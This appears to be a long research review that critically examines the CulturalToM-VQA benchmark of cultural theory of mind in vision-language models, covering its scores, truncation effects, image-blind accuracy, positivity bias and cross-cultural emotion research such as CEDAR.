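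The three people behind the human score hardly ever missed a question, though they are unlikely to know the customs of 30 countries. One reason is that the questions often supply the custom. In the norm questions, according to Al Nazi and colleagues, the text gives the cultural expectation and the picture shows what the person did. A good score is therefore stronger evidence that a model can apply a custom it has just read about than that it already knew the custom. The questions that local people wrote for CVQA seem to have been harder for models. GPT-4o, the best model that Romero and colleagues tested, scored 75.4% on them in English, while Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller model from the same year, scored 94.5% on the new questions about CVQA photographs.

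### What ten models scored

The ten models are all open, meaning that anyone can download them, and have about 6 to 11 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered under three prompts. One asked for the letter of the answer and nothing else, and another asked the model to think step by step first. The third, called compositional chain-of-thought, had the model list the objects in the picture with their attributes and relationships, then answer with the help of that list. These are the accuracies, in percent:

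| Model | Released | Letter only | Step by step | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | May 2023 | 25.7 | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| IDEFICS-9B-Instruct | August 2023 | 21.0 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | August 2023 | 57.5 | 42.1 | 62.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | September 2023 | 43.3 | 50.8 | 45.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | January 2024 | 71.3 | 60.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
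| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | September 2024 | 15.8 | 41.2 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 93.9 | 39.2 | 92.4 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | March 2025 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | August 2025 | 88.2 | 31.9 | 91.6 |

Nearly all the progress came between January and August 2024. LLaVA-Next-7B never scored above 77%, while Qwen2-VL-7B, released seven months later and about the same size, scored above 91% with every prompt. Scores have barely changed since. With 5,095 questions, sampling error alone is about ±0.7 points for a score near 94%, so the leading models are nearly tied.

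The older models' scores depend so much on the prompt that ranking them is of little use. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised InstructBLIP-Vicuna's score by 39 points and lowered Qwen-VL-Chat's by 15.

Some of the low scores probably reflect answers in the wrong form. Al Nazi and colleagues also report macro-F1, the average of four scores, one for each letter from A to D. Each score combines how often the model is right when it picks that letter with how often it picks the letter when it should. IDEFICS scored 0.093 with the letter-only prompt, the lowest figure in the paper. A model that always gives the same letter would get about 25% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.10. IDEFICS seems to have done almost exactly that, regardless of what it could tell about the people in the pictures.

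### Answers that were cut off

Two of the best models scored much lower when they reasoned step by step, which the revised paper traces to a limit of 256 tokens on each response. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 93.9% to 39.2%, and InternVL from 88.2% to 31.9%. Many responses reached the limit while the model was still writing out its reasoning, so they never gave an answer.

When Al Nazi and colleagues doubled the limit to 512 tokens, InternVL scored 89.1% and Qwen2.5-VL 90.9%. At 1,024 tokens they scored 92.0% and 90.7%. Given enough tokens, step-by-step reasoning raised InternVL's score by about four points compared with the letter-only prompt and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by about three. The paper's main results table still lists the low scores, which could easily mislead anyone who reads only that table.

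The published figures also give a rough estimate of how many answers were missing for models that nobody reran. Suppose a model gives no usable letter on a share *u* of the questions and answers a share *a* of the rest correctly. Its accuracy is *A* = *a*(1 − *u*). If the gaps and errors are spread evenly over the four letters, its macro-F1 is *F* = 2*A*/(2 − *u*), so *u* = 2 − 2*A*/*F*.

For Qwen2.5-VL at 256 tokens, *A* is 0.392 and *F* is 0.550, which gives an estimate that 57% of the answers were missing and 92% of the rest were right. For InternVL, the estimates are 65% and 91%. Both accuracy estimates are within two points of what the models scored when they had enough tokens to finish, so the method works in the cases we can check.

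With step-by-step prompting, about 53% of Llama-3.2-11B's answers seem to be missing, and about 87% of the rest were right. The 87% may slightly overstate Llama's accuracy, because the questions it finished in time could have been easier. With the letter-only prompt, about half the answers were missing and only a third of the rest were right, so something else was going wrong too. Al Nazi and colleagues cite Llama as evidence that a larger model does not necessarily have better theory of mind. Their general point may be true, but a model that often fails to give an answer is poor evidence for it. The published reruns cover only InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL.

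### False belief, norms and the hardest level

False belief was the hardest of the six tasks, with scores from 19.2% to 83.0%, and social norm violations were the next hardest. Models scored higher on mental state attribution, non-literal communication and multi-agent reasoning. The four strongest models scored between 82% and 99% across the tasks.

The lowest false-belief score, 19%, is worse than guessing and is weak evidence about how well a model reasons about beliefs. With the letter-only prompt, three of the ten models scored near or below chance on the whole test. One of them, Llama, scored 15.8% with that prompt but 64.3% when it listed the contents of the picture first. Missing and repeated answer letters are enough to explain the below-chance scores here, unlike those in SimpleToM, which pointed to a consistent error.

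Qwen2.5-VL, at the top of the range, lost 6.1 percentage points on the whole test. About three in 13 questions test false belief. If no model got more than 83% of those right, they account for at least 3.9 of the points Qwen2.5-VL lost. It must then have answered about 97% of the other questions correctly, which is close to the human level.

The human test had 481 questions, 37 from each combination of task and level, and the majority vote was wrong on eight. Even if all eight were false-belief questions, people would have scored 93% on that task, so the best model was at least ten points behind. This is a real weakness on these questions, but the cause may not be poor reasoning about beliefs.

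By the same reasoning, even if all of Qwen2.5-VL's remaining errors were on norm questions, it still scored about 86% on them. It is fair to say that the older models struggle with social norms, but less so of Qwen2.5-VL, the best model.

Al Nazi and colleagues report that recent models scored 97–100% at Level 1, but that even top performers dropped to 56–87% at Level 4. The 56% score can't belong to any of the four strongest models, which all scored at least 88% overall. Level 4 makes up five of the 13 combinations, so a model that scored 56% there would reach only 83% overall even with every other answer right. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-VL must have scored at least 84% at Level 4.

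The levels also contain different tasks, so the drop is hard to interpret. Level 1 consists entirely of mental state attribution, and Level 4 has none. Multi-agent reasoning appears only at Level 4 but was among the easier tasks, so false belief and norms more likely explain why Level 4 is hard. Following one task, such as false belief, from Level 2 to Level 4 would better show whether complexity itself matters.

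### Do models do worse on some countries?

The revised paper's abstract reports regional gaps of 20–30%, based on four recent models and only the CVQA photographs. Most models scored above 95% for Colombia, France, Mexico and Romania, but InternVL scored about 70–75% for Argentina and Russia. Al Nazi and colleagues call this strong evidence that models do not reason equally well about all cultures.

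CulturalToM-VQA has only 83 photographs and 1,078 questions. If they are spread evenly over CVQA's 30 countries, each country has about 36 questions, based on an average of fewer than three photographs. A score of 75% on 36 questions has a 95% margin of error of ±14 percentage points, using the usual formula 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of questions.

The real margin is wider, because the formula treats the questions as independent. About 13 questions share each photograph and the description GPT-4.1 wrote for it, so one confusing photograph can cause several errors. The standard correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per photograph and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 would raise ±14 to about ±21.

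The paper also picks out the most extreme country scores, which chance alone could produce. If InternVL's true accuracy were 88% in every country, then under the same assumptions the lowest of 30 country scores would typically be in the low 70s, which is about what the paper reports. Chance could also explain the perfect scores. Qwen2-VL got 94.5% on the CVQA part as a whole, and a model with that accuracy has about a one in eight chance of getting 36 independent questions all right, so about four of the 30 countries would have perfect scores.

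This argument depends heavily on the number of countries. If the nine that the paper names were the only ones, each would have about 120 questions, and the margin would be ±8 points, or ±11 with the correction. A score of 70% would then be hard to explain by chance. The true number of countries is probably between nine and thirty, the maximum possible.

The pattern across models is also odd for a cultural effect. Qwen2-VL had a perfect score for Russia, which was one of InternVL's worst countries. If Russian scenes were rare in the models' training data, all four models would probably do badly. A few unusual photographs that confuse only some models would explain the scores at least as well. GPT-4.1 could also move the harder questions to another cultural setting, so a wrong answer about a Russian photograph is not always a mistake about Russia.

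Regional gaps may still exist, but 83 photographs are too few to measure them by country. CVQA itself has at least 200 questions for each country-language pair, which would reduce the simple margin of error at 75% accuracy to ±6 points.

CulturalToM-VQA asks all its questions in English, which probably hides another gap, between English and local languages. When Romero and colleagues asked their questions in both, LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped from 49.6% in English to 35.5% in the local languages, while GPT-4o hardly changed, from 75.4% to 74.3%. The models in CulturalToM-VQA are closer in size to LLaVA, so they might answer questions in Mongolian or Breton less well than their scores suggest.

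### Stronger models and other tests

The newer models, which Al Nazi and colleagues call "frontier" models, are all small, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026. The researchers did not test GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions. No scores on CulturalToM-VQA appear to have been published for any later model, so it is unknown whether the false-belief gap has closed on this test.

Other tests give only indirect evidence. On *CoMMET*, which uses different questions and does not focus on culture, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 93.2% overall and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76.9%, but on one group of questions Opus scored 57.1% and Haiku less than 5%. Stronger models may therefore do much better on average and still have a specific weakness. *NormViz* (2026), a newer test, covers how models reason about pictures from different cultures, but its scores can't be compared directly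 with these.

Running today's models on CulturalToM-VQA would be useful mainly for the separate false-belief score. On the overall score, the best small model is already within five points of people, and some of the remaining errors may come from doubtful answer keys. Al Nazi and colleagues themselves warn that a high score does not prove cultural competence in real use. Zhang and colleagues worry more broadly that in tests with natural scenes, faces, dialogue and setting offer shortcuts to the right answer. On CulturalToM-VQA, models may not even need the scene to find a shortcut, since Qwen2.5-VL scored almost as well without the photographs, apparently helped by a tendency to choose the most pleasant option.

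## Whether models need the picture: image-blind scores and positivity bias

A high score on CulturalToM-VQA is evidence that a model can read people from pictures only if each step of this argument holds:

1. The model chooses the right answer.
2. It would not have chosen that answer without the picture.
3. It therefore worked out the person's mental state from the picture.

Accuracy figures show that the answers are right, but not that the picture mattered. To check that, Al Nazi and colleagues removed the photographs and put the same questions to three of their ten models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the picture, for each collection of photographs:

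| Model | CulturalVQA | CVQA | FindingEmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat (August 2023) | 39.8 → 60.9 | 39.1 → 61.7 | 37.3 → 55.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (August 2024) | 93.5 → 93.6 | 94.2 → 94.5 | 90.5 → 91.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (January 2025) | 94.6 → 95.7 | 94.0 → 94.2 | 90.5 → 92.9 |

The oldest model gained about 20 points from the pictures, and the two newer models gained almost nothing. Qwen2.5-VL scored about 92.2% on the whole test without pictures, only about 85 questions short of its normal score. It got roughly 400 questions wrong without pictures, so adding them could have corrected its answers on at most 8% of the test.

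Because of this result, we can't tell from Qwen2.5-VL's score whether it uses the photographs or ignores them. It may read a face correctly and also be able to guess the answer from the text, in which case removing the picture would not change its answer.

A model may use the picture to answer without inferring anyone's mental state. In the funeral scene, it could answer "grief" because it recognised the coffin, without registering the widow's tears.

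### Questions that people called unanswerable

Al Nazi and colleagues give two examples of questions that all three models answered correctly without the picture, although their human annotators said nobody could. One is about what a group of children are feeling, judging by their expressions and gestures. The models all answered that the children were happy together, rather than disappointed in the activity, nervous about being outside, or confused about their surroundings. The other is about a boy sitting in a basin, and the models all answered that he was comfortable, rather than worried, bored, or upset that someone was watching him.

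Both questions are about visible feelings, and recent models score close to 100% on questions of this kind. These examples therefore cast more doubt on the models' supposed strength in explicit inference than on their supposed weakness.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because the annotators judged whether the text contained enough evidence, while the models had to choose an answer. A person who had to guess would probably also choose happiness, since people often photograph children who are enjoying themselves. Al Nazi and colleagues report no score for people guessing without the pictures, so it is unclear how far 92% is above what people would score.

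### Word patterns

The correct options might contain words that give them away. Al Nazi and colleagues tested this with a simple text classifier that weights each word by how often it appears in a question and how rare it is elsewhere, then predicts the letter of the answer. Its accuracy stayed near 25%, the chance level.

That result was close to guaranteed, because the classifier received the words of the question and all four options in one pool, and the team had shuffled the options at random. Even if the right option always contained the word "respect", the pool would show only that the word appeared somewhere, not which option contained it. A fairer classifier would score each option separately and choose the one with the highest score.

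Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe a stronger check. They split a test into five parts, train a text-only language model on the questions and answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until they have scored the model on every question. Comparing the result with the model's score before training separates its prior knowledge from what it learned from patterns in the test.

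Training added 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning built from question templates, but nothing on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the pictures. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without pictures comes mostly from knowledge the model already had.

Running this check on CulturalToM-VQA would require a fairly weak language model, because one that already scores 92% has little room to improve. The roughly 13 questions about each photograph would also need to stay in the same part of the data, since GPT-4.1 wrote them from one shared description. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) presents a set of picture tests in Polish and includes another useful control, in which the model gets the answer options but not the question. A high score on CulturalToM-VQA in that condition would suggest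 that GPT-4.1 wrote right answers in a recognisable way.

### How much positivity bias explains

Al Nazi and colleagues favour a different explanation, which they call social desirability bias. They argue that without a picture, models choose the most pleasant or socially approved option, which is often right. Their annotators had removed content that stereotyped people or portrayed them without dignity, so the correct answers tend to describe harmony and competence.

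To measure this, they used a sentiment model, which estimates how likely a text is to be positive. Always choosing the most positive of the four options would score between 45% and 56%, depending on the collection. That is about twice the 25% expected by chance, so the answer key is clearly skewed toward positive options.

The three models chose the most positive option between 39% and 57% of the time. Al Nazi and colleagues compare these rates with the 25% expected from random choice, but a model that answered every question correctly would also exceed 25%. On the CulturalVQA photographs, the most positive option is the right answer 56.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL chose it 55.6% of the time, which is no more often than a model that answered every question correctly would.

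Their measure of excess positivity avoids this problem by counting only wrong answers. For each wrong answer *i*, *O* is 1 if the chosen option is more positive than the right one and 0 if it is not, while *E* is the share of the three wrong options that are more positive than the right one. Excess positivity is the average difference over all *W* wrong answers:

Excess = (1/*W*) × Σ (*Oᵢ* − *Eᵢ*)

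Suppose that one of the three wrong options is more positive than the right answer. A model that picks it adds 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 to the sum, and a model that picks either of the others subtracts 1/3. A model whose errors have nothing to do with positivity will average about zero. These are the results without pictures, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | CulturalVQA | CVQA | FindingEmo |
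|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.6) | 1.0 (−1.8 to 3.9) | 0.9 (−0.7 to 2.6) |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.4 (3.5 to 19.3) | 7.9 (0.0 to 15.3) | 7.6 (3.8 to 11.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1 (3.7 to 19.6) | 0.5 (−6.7 to 7.7) | 4.6 (1.0 to 8.1) |

All nine estimates are positive, but three of the intervals include negative values and a fourth starts at zero. The bias is probably real, at least in Qwen2-VL, and fairly small.

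Al Nazi and colleagues also analyzed errors on just the questions where the most positive option was wrong. On the CulturalVQA photographs, Qwen2.5-VL chose that option in 55.6% of these errors, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. This is their most striking figure, but the width of its confidence interval implies that it comes from only 36 errors, 20 of which were the most positive option.

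The published rates imply that the most positive option was wrong on 513 of the 1,170 CulturalVQA questions. Qwen2.5-VL made those 36 errors on these questions, so it answered 477 of the 513 correctly, or 93%, without seeing a picture. On the 657 questions where the most positive option was right, it scored 96%. The same calculation for all three collections gives about 90% when the most positive option was wrong and 94% when it was right.

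A model that relied on positivity alone would have answered all 513 of those questions wrong. Positivity bias can therefore account for only a few points of the image-blind score, and Al Nazi and colleagues overstate its role when they write that it largely drives the models' performance. In their later analysis, they write more cautiously that the bias does not fully account for the high scores.

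The true effect may be larger, because sentiment is not the same as social approval. "She accepts the envelope out of duty" describes a proper thing for a widow to do, but a sentiment model may rate it as neutral. These figures would therefore only partly capture a model's preference for proper behaviour over pleasant wording.

### General social knowledge

Without the image, a model has mostly its knowledge of how people usually behave and the clues in the question. For example, children in a group are more often happy than confused about their surroundings. The text of the harder questions also states the custom or describes what someone doesn't know, and a good reader can often work out the rest.

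The change over time fits this explanation. Between Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy on questions about the CulturalVQA photographs rose by 35 points with the pictures and by 55 points without them. Better handling of text alone could account for all the apparent progress in reading people from pictures. Memorised answers are an unlikely cause, because all three models were released before the questions.

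Some of this knowledge belongs in a good theory of mind, provided the model revises its expectation when the picture contradicts it. The broken vase, for example, contradicted the expected reading of the teenager's lowered gaze. CulturalToM-VQA has too few such pictures to show whether the models revise their expectations.

### Did safety training cause the bias?

Al Nazi and colleagues attribute the positivity bias to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer kind and harmless answers, the model may learn to prefer them everywhere. This is plausible, but the researchers did not compare any model before and after that training. A model could also learn from ordinary text and captions to expect pleasant scenes.

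*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tested eleven language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, asking for the probability that something would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. A model counts as optimistic if the two add up to more than 100%. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from +14.6 before the training to +9.0 after it. Scores fell for all five Qwen models and rose for all four Llama models.

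If this measure captured positivity, it would count against the safety-training explanation for the same model family that Al Nazi and colleagues tested without pictures. But it is an odd measure of optimism. A model that gave success a 90% probability and failure 10% would score zero however unlikely success was, and one that gave high probabilities to everything would count as optimistic. The questions were also text-only and had nothing to do with mental states. The safest reading is that the same stage of training can have opposite effects in different families.

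Other evidence is more favourable to Al Nazi and colleagues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy* (2026) studies a related group of biases, in which a model changes its answer because of a hint in the prompt. In four of five model families, models changed their answers only 0.2–4% as often before assistant training as after it. Qwen was the exception, perhaps because its developers had used earlier assistant models to filter and partly write its initial training data. A Qwen model from before assistant training is therefore not a clean baseline for measuring the effect of that training.

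*Position* (2025), a paper on image generators, shows how a preference for pleasant content could arise. The reward models that score pictures during training gave lower scores to negative emotions, even when the prompt asked for them. One generator trained heavily on such scores drew happy faces reliably but failed on most negative emotions. It is unknown whether something similar happens in models that answer questions about pictures.

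### Could positivity bias create the gap between skills?

Models do worst on false belief and social norms, where the right answer often describes a mistake or an offence, such as "he wrongly thinks she is ignoring him" or "her red jacket is disrespectful". The right answer to an emotion question is more often pleasant. A model that favoured pleasant answers would therefore lose points on false belief and norms and gain them on emotion, even if it were equally good at all three. This is an inference from Al Nazi and colleagues' results, not an argument they make, and no published study has tested it.

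For example, suppose a model knows the answer to 80% of the questions in both tasks and picks the most positive option on the rest. If that option is right for 70% of the emotion questions it guesses on but only 20% of the false-belief ones, the model will score 94% on emotion and 84% on false belief. The ten-point gap would look like a weakness in implicit inference, even though the model knows the same share of answers in both tasks.

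The real effect is probably smaller. Without pictures, Qwen2.5-VL did only about four points worse when the right answer was not the most positive option. No model exceeded 83% on false belief, while Qwen2.5-VL averaged about 97% on the other tasks. If the four-point drop were the same in every task, it could explain at most four points of that gap. The drop might be larger on false-belief questions, where the model is less sure of the answer. But when the question is whether an envelope is in a drawer or a handbag, neither option is more positive, so the argument works better for norms than for beliefs about location.

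Al Nazi and colleagues break down the positivity measures and the image-blind scores by photograph collection but not by task. To test whether positivity bias causes the gap between emotion and false-belief questions, they would need accuracy by task, separately for questions where the most positive option is correct and questions where it isn't. If positivity bias is the cause, emotion questions with unpleasant answers, such as the one about the widow, should be about as hard as false-belief questions with unpleasant answers. If models do worse on false belief in both groups, something else causes the gap. The questions and code are public, so this would take little new work.

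Image-blind scores by task would also help. In a false-belief question, the photograph shows the real situation, which may lead the model to answer from the picture. If accuracy on these questions rose without the picture, the difficulty would be in disregarding visible facts rather than in working out the belief.

### Model judges that rarely give low ratings

Much stronger models also lean positive, even when they can see the picture. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a test called VOIR DIRE from 626 image-question pairs, half showing American and half mainland Chinese food, clothing or buildings. The answers are ratings from 1 to 5, for example of how good a convenience-store meal looks. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated every item. Annotators largely agreed within each group, but the two groups' ratings were almost unrelated (*r* = −0.12).

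The six models tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Scout, GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash, most of them from 2026. Depending on the model, only 6–16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. On the 213 items that the American annotators rated 2 or lower, the models did so only 10–24% of the time. Showing the models five sample ratings, one at each level, did not help, and on Chinese images it increased the share of 5s.

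The models' ratings were also closer to those of annotators from the culture the image came from. On Chinese images, they differed from the Chinese annotators' ratings by 0.94 points on average and from the Americans' by 1.83. On American images, they were slightly closer to the Americans' ratings. On Chinese images, models from both American and Chinese companies were closer to the Chinese annotators, though the Chinese companies' models leaned a little further that way.

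Lee and colleagues say the models fail in two separate ways, by avoiding low ratings and by defaulting to one culture's norm. The evidence for the second is weaker, as they partly acknowledge. Judging by the published averages, each group rated images of its own culture more generously than the other group did. A model that rates all images generously will therefore end up closer to the Chinese group on Chinese images and to the American group on American ones, without favouring either culture. Lee and colleagues reply that the models still lean towards the Chinese ratings when told to answer as a typical American. But those instructions raised the share of low ratings on the 213 items to 22–27% at best, so the models kept much of their generosity too.

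VOIR DIRE has only ten annotators and uses computer-generated images, although a small check with 60 real photographs showed a weaker version of the same pattern. It measures taste and appropriateness rather than mental states, but it is relevant to questions about offence because a model that rarely rates anything below 3 is likely to miss that a guest's red jacket would upset a grieving family.

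### Image-blind answering in newer models

Nobody appears to have published image-blind scores on CulturalToM-VQA for the strongest models of 2026, but such models also do well without pictures on other tests. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images or video from six general and medical tests. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy on average, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-VL on CulturalToM-VQA.

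The wording of the prompt can affect image-blind scores. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just asked the question. When just asked the question, models often described an image that did not exist. Testers who ask for a guess may therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

Other results from late 2026 vary widely with the questions:

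- In *HumanVQA* (2026), which covers general picture questions, models scored 49–60% without the image and 57–94% with it.
- *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5, correctly answered 46.1% of 4,751 questions without the image.
- In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), models that received visual noise in place of the picture averaged about 95% on ordinary commonsense questions. They did far worse on questions about pictures that contradict expectations.

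CulturalToM-VQA looks most like the ordinary commonsense questions, since its photographs mostly show people feeling what one would expect. In *NormViz*, by contrast, models generally did better when they also received a written description of the picture, so the picture's content seems to matter there.

One remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this with three tests and kept about a quarter of the questions. On a microscopy test, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images then fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This method leaves questions where the text suggests a wrong answer or the answer key is wrong. On CulturalToM-VQA, it would leave at most 400 or so questions. About 600 of the original questions may have doubtful answers, so those left could be mostly faulty.

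Choosing better pictures is more promising. Hanini (2026), in *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, argues for this in tests of Arab culture, where a model may report Islamic art because the photograph comes from an Arab country, whether or not any is visible. Detecting this requires items in which the culturally plausible answer differs from what the picture shows. For theory of mind, a tester could pair the photograph of the happy children with one of a similar group of frightened children, keeping the question and options the same. A model that always answers "happiness" would get only one of the two right and so fail the pair.

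## Emotion: reading an expression and knowing what an event means to people

"How does the widow feel?" looked like the easiest question about the funeral photograph, because her tears seem to answer it. But tears show only that she is crying. She may be grieving, or relieved that a long illness is over, or doing what her relatives expect of a widow. People who look at the photograph will also have feelings about it, and these depend on what a coffin and a white envelope mean to them. A question about emotion can therefore concern three different things, and each needs a different source for the right answer:

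| | Example question | Who can set the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed emotion | What does the widow's face express? | People who look at her face |
| Felt emotion | What is she feeling? | The widow |
| Aroused emotion | What would people in this community feel at such an event? | A sample of people from the community |

Naming the emotion a face displays is explicit inference. Working out what a person feels is implicit inference when the face does not show the feeling or shows a different one. The emotion a scene arouses may not appear in the picture, since the people who feel it can be outside the frame.

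### Displayed and felt emotion

*Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research on facial expressions, describes the link between feelings and faces as weak and variable, although people do smile more often when they are happy than when they are not. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who doubts that expressions are universal, says people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. They also scowl when they are concentrating. A model that calls a scowling man angry may therefore be wrong about how he feels, even if most viewers would agree with it.

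*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* is a rare attempt to measure both what people feel and what their faces show. Participants, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watched 2,185 evocative videos and reported what they felt, and the researchers analysed 45,231 of their facial reactions. The reports varied along 21 dimensions, and facial movements predicted at least 12 of them. Many movements accompanied similar feelings in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity. A viewer who judges the strength of a feeling by the strength of the expression could therefore misjudge people from another country.

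### Do people read faces the same way everywhere?

In *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, Elfenbein and Ambady (2002) pooled earlier studies and found that people everywhere recognised emotions at better than chance rates. People did better with faces from their own national, ethnic or regional group, though this advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact. *Basic emotion method used on non-Western samples*, a page on the website for Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, gives average recognition rates of just under 80% for people's own culture and 68% for others.

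The psychologist David Matsumoto objected that many such studies could not separate the effect of the viewer's culture from the effect of the photographs. If Americans read American faces better than Japanese ones, the American photographs may simply show clearer expressions. To separate the two, researchers need to show both sets of photographs to both groups. *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception* reports no own-group advantage, but some groups' faces were easier to read, and some groups were better at reading faces. It also cites a Canadian study in which South Asian and white participants both did better with South Asian faces. Elfenbein and Ambady had found that study design did not seem to change the size of the advantage, so the dispute is not settled. An AI model may likewise score low on one country's photographs because the expressions in them are less clear.

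People from different cultures also differ in how much they use surrounding faces to judge a person's emotion. In *Placing the Face in Context*, Masuda, Ellsworth and colleagues (2008) showed 39 American and 36 Japanese students cartoons of a person among four others, varying the central and surrounding expressions independently. The surrounding faces influenced the Japanese students' judgments of the central person's emotion, but not the Americans'. In a second study, eye tracking showed that Japanese participants looked more at the surrounding people than Americans did.

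Masuda and colleagues expected context to change how strong or mixed an emotion seemed, not which emotion people named. A multiple-choice question with one label per emotion would miss most of that difference. Scoring can also favour one way of looking. In Stanley, Zhang and colleagues' *Cultural differences in gaze and emotion recognition*, Americans were more accurate than Chinese participants at recognising the emotion on a central face when the other faces showed different emotions. But this scoring assumes that the central face alone determines the right answer, and viewers in different cultures may not share that assumption.

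The longest-running dispute is over whether facial expressions are universal. In 2012, Rachael Jack and colleagues showed 15 European and 15 Chinese participants animated faces with varying combinations of muscle movements, to reconstruct how each person pictured six basic emotions. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* reports that the Europeans had a distinct set of movements for each emotion, while the Chinese participants' sets overlapped. The Europeans' mental images carried more information around the mouth, and the Chinese participants' carried more around the eyes.

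Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, came closer to the universal view. They and their co-workers trained one neural network to label 16 expressions and used others to label what was happening in 6 million videos from 144 countries, then measured which expressions went with which events. The face labelled "awe", for example, was more common in videos with fireworks. These associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions. For half of the videos, the context labels came only from the accompanying text, so the faces could not influence them (Cowen and Prasad, 2021, *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe*).

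The 70% figure describes when people make certain faces, not how many expressions have the same meaning everywhere. The people who labelled the training clips were all English speakers in India, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, so the network applied one group's reading to every country. Cowen told the magazine that the team does not claim to know what somebody feels from their facial movements. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) avoided relying on one group of raters by asking 5,833 people in six countries to copy expressions from photographs and rate them in their own language.

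Jack's and Cowen's findings are compatible, because people in two countries could make similar faces at a wedding and still picture a typical angry face differently. Viewers who agree on what an expression shows may also react to it differently. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias* gives the example of a broad smile, which people often associate with competence in Western societies but may associate with naivety or incompetence in Eastern ones.

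### CEDAR: one event, seven answer keys

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a test of how the same event affects people in different cultures. The paper gives the example of a scene with white lanterns. In East Asia the scene typically suggests mourning, because people associate white lanterns with funerals, while viewers elsewhere may find it tranquil or even festive. A model could read every face in such a picture correctly and still not know about this cultural difference.

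CEDAR has 400 questions with pictures and 1,166 without, each in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. The model chooses one of 14 emotions. At least five native speakers of each language labelled every item, and the majority choice became the right answer for that language. If there was no majority, two more people voted. CEDAR therefore uses the same pictures for every language but scores each language against its own answers, which CulturalToM-VQA does not do. However, the prompts do not name a culture, so the model has to infer it from the language.

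One picture question is about someone who has moved to a new city and is meeting people through friends. Asked "How do you feel after this initial greeting?", Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers chose happiness, while Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment. Another question is about a teacher preparing to discuss a student's behaviour with the student. The answer is sympathy in English, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish, but fear in Japanese. CEDAR's overall scores combine questions about how an event makes the respondent feel, like the first, with questions about what a person in the picture feels, like the second.

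Dai and colleagues tested 17 models, 15 of them with pictures. These are some of the picture scores, in percent, with a comparison row calculated from the published label counts:

| Model | English | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 50.3 | 45.8 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (2025) | 50.4 | 39.9 | 35.9 | 34.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 48.4 | 38.6 | 30.0 | 30.5 | 39.8 |
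| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 49.6 | 39.9 | 36.7 | 33.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 36.3 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Always answering "contentment" | 31.5 | 29.8 | 26.8 | 27.0 | 28.0 |

Guessing randomly among 14 emotions would score 7%, but contentment is the right answer so often that always choosing it would score 28%. Gemini scored only two points above that 28% in Japanese, and GPT-4o scored slightly below it in Chinese.

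The models chose lively emotions such as surprise and amusement too often, and quiet ones such as contentment and embarrassment too rarely. Gemini chose amusement three times as often as it was the correct answer, and contentment only 58% as often. That alone lowered its score by at least 12 points. A bias toward positive emotions doesn't explain this well, because Gemini chose contentment too rarely and anger nearly twice as often as it should have.

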